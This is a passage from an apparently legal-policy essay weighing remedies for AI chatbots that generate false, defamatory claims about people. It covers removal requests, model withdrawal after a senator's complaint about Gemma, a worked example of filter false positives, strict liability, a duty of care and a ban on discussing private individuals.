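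The blocks did not affect OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. If the clinic had used recruitment software built on the API, blocking the nurse's name in ChatGPT would not have helped her.

OpenAI now offers a more specific procedure. Its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that some privacy laws let people ask the company to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. According to 報新聞, people without an account can also apply. Applicants must explain what is wrong and prove their identity, and OpenAI decides each request individually. It is unclear whether any of the 2024 name blocks are still in force.

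### Retraining a model or withdrawing it

Retraining changes the model itself, so in principle it could also protect people who use the API. But an order to retrain over one statement would be hard to justify. Retraining is expensive and could change millions of unrelated answers, and the new version might still generate a false conviction for the nurse from general patterns. Developers already replace their models often, so a court could more sensibly require them to test each new version for the old error before release.

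Withdrawing a model is even more drastic. On October 30, 2025, Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google about Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download (Blackburn, 2025). When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 election campaign, with links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. Her campaign was in 1998, and nobody had made such an accusation.

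The next evening, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. A TechCrunch report, reprinted in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio After Senator Blackburn Accuses Model* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), quotes Google as saying it had "never intended this to be a consumer tool". Developers could still use Gemma through the API. Blackburn objected that developers had also built downloaded copies into hundreds of other products, and that Google could not recall those copies.

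She was right about this limit, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can stop distributing it but cannot delete their copies. Gemma was also back in AI Studio by April 2026 with a new version, Gemma 4. The Next Web (2026) reported that the Gemma family had over 400 million downloads and 100,000 variants.

Blackburn also argued that the harm was a design choice, because Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). One question is weak evidence, particularly as Starbuck alleges that Gemini invented crimes about him. But a negligence claim needs this kind of comparison, since it suggests that a safer design exists. Google could reply that Gemma is designed to be small enough to run on a customer's own equipment,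 and that Gemini's safeguards may not fit into such a model.

Blackburn went far beyond her own case when she told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. A court order to do this over one false answer would also block millions of lawful ones, so it would plainly fail the necessity test. A senator's letter does not have to pass any test, because Google was free to ignore it. But officials have power over companies in other ways, and Blackburn had first raised the subject at a Senate hearing on how government pressure leads technology companies to silence people.

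### What a filter costs in lawful answers

Most developers would respond to legal pressure with an automatic filter that blocks suspicious answers before the user sees them. Whether a filter is proportionate depends on how many harmless answers it also blocks. The numbers in the following example are invented.

If a model gives 10 million answers about named people and 0.05% of them are false and damaging, there are 5,000 such falsehoods. A filter that stops 80% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 9,995,000 answers would stop 4,000 falsehoods and block 99,950 harmless answers. Users would lose about 25 harmless answers for every falsehood stopped.

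This happens even though the filter wrongly blocks only one harmless answer in a hundred, because harmless answers are so much more common than damaging falsehoods. If *p* is the share of answers that are false and damaging, *s* the share of these that the filter stops, and *b* the share of harmless answers that it blocks by mistake, the filter blocks *b*(1 − *p*) / (*sp*) harmless answers for each falsehood it stops. When *p* is tiny, this number is large even for a good filter.

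The most effective improvement is therefore to apply the filter where falsehoods are more common. Suppose 100,000 of the answers accuse someone of a crime, and these include 3,000 of the 5,000 falsehoods.

| | All answers about named people | Only accusations of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the filter examines | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| False and damaging answers among them | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Falsehoods stopped | 4,000 | 2,400 |
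| Harmless answers blocked | 99,950 | 970 |
| Harmless answers lost per falsehood stopped | about 25 | about 0.4 |
| Falsehoods that still reach users | 1,000 | 2,600 |

The narrow filter stops more than half as many falsehoods as the broad one and blocks about a hundredth as many harmless answers. Extending it to everything would stop another 1,600 falsehoods but block another 98,980 harmless answers, about 62 for each additional falsehood stopped. Those additional falsehoods would also tend to be less serious, since none is an accusation of a crime.

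The narrow filter may do worse in practice than these figures suggest. True and false accusations look alike, so it could easily block 10% of the true ones instead of 1%. Users would then lose 9,700 answers, including accurate reports about corrupt ministers, or about four answers for each falsehood stopped. The loss would be smaller if the filter sent each suspicious answer to a second system that checked it against a source, instead of refusing outright.

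The broad filter could be worthwhile despite a ratio of 25 to 1, for example if a false accusation did $1,000 of harm on average and a lost answer cost the user ten cents. But Article 19 allows only the least intrusive measure that achieves the purpose, so a state that required the broad filter would have to explain why the narrow one was not enough.

### A criminal offence

A legislature could make it a crime for a developer to let its model defame someone. The best argument for this is that a rich company may treat damages as a business expense, but its managers would take a personal prosecution seriously. Prosecutors could also act for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

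The offence fails the necessity test for unintended falsehoods, because civil liability can protect reputation with less intrusion. Fear of prosecution would give managers a reason to choose the broadest filter available. The nurse would still bear her financial loss unless the criminal court also ordered compensation. The case for the offence is stronger against a person who deliberately uses a model to fabricate and spread an accusation, but a state doesn't need a special law on AI to deal with deliberate lies.

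### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer would bear the nurse's loss. This protects her more fully than any other civil rule, and it does not directly restrict what the model can output.

But strict liability gives the developer a reason to choose a filter that does more harm than good. In the example above, extending the narrow filter to all answers blocks 98,980 more harmless ones. At two cents each, the developer loses about $2,000 in income. Extending the filter also prevents 1,600 falsehoods, which would have cost the developer $160,000 at an average of $100 in damages, so it will choose the broad filter. If each lost answer was worth two dollars to the person who asked, users lose almost $198,000, which is more than the harm prevented. The developer has no reason to count that loss, because nobody can sue it for refusing to answer.

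A state would struggle to justify that result under Article 19, which strengthens the case for limiting strict liability to unsourced accusations that a private person committed a crime. Even then, courts should award damages only for proven losses.

### A duty of care with correction after notice

This rule requires the developer to take reasonable precautions before release and to correct a specific falsehood soon after someone proves it. The developer can do both while continuing to answer lawful questions, and a court deciding what is reasonable can consider the harmless answers that a stricter filter would block. The rule is therefore the easiest of the civil rules to reconcile with Article 19.

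A bare denial, such as a letter from a minister rejecting a bribery accusation, should not trigger the duty to correct. The developer should also record what it removes and why, so that journalists can challenge removals.

The serious objection is that a careful developer owes the nurse nothing for the first false answer. She bears the whole loss, although she did nothing wrong and the developer profited from the service. A compensation fund could cover some of these losses. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. If five of the 5,000 false answers in the example each cost someone $20,000, a levy of one cent on each of the 10 million answers would pay for them. Because the levy would be the same for every answer, it would give developers no reason to refuse risky questions. It would also give them no reason to reduce errors, so it could only supplement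 the duty of care.

### A ban on discussing private individuals

A legislature might instead forbid chatbots to discuss anyone who is not a public figure. The clinic manager would then have received no answer, and the nurse might have got the job. Supporters could also argue that strangers seldom need a chatbot's account of a private person's life, and that preventing harm is better than relying on lawsuits most people cannot afford.

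The ban would block far more than false accusations. A user could not ask for help with a reference for a former colleague, or check whether a local builder had a conviction for fraud. The nurse could not use a chatbot to write about how she exposed the theft. Developers would also have to decide who counts as private, and many people, like Hood when he reported the bribery, are private until they do something the public should know about.

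The ban would shift the loss from the person defamed to everyone who had good reason to ask, and they would have no remedy either. The ban fails the necessity test because a much narrower rule against unsourced accusations of crime would protect the nurse almost as well.
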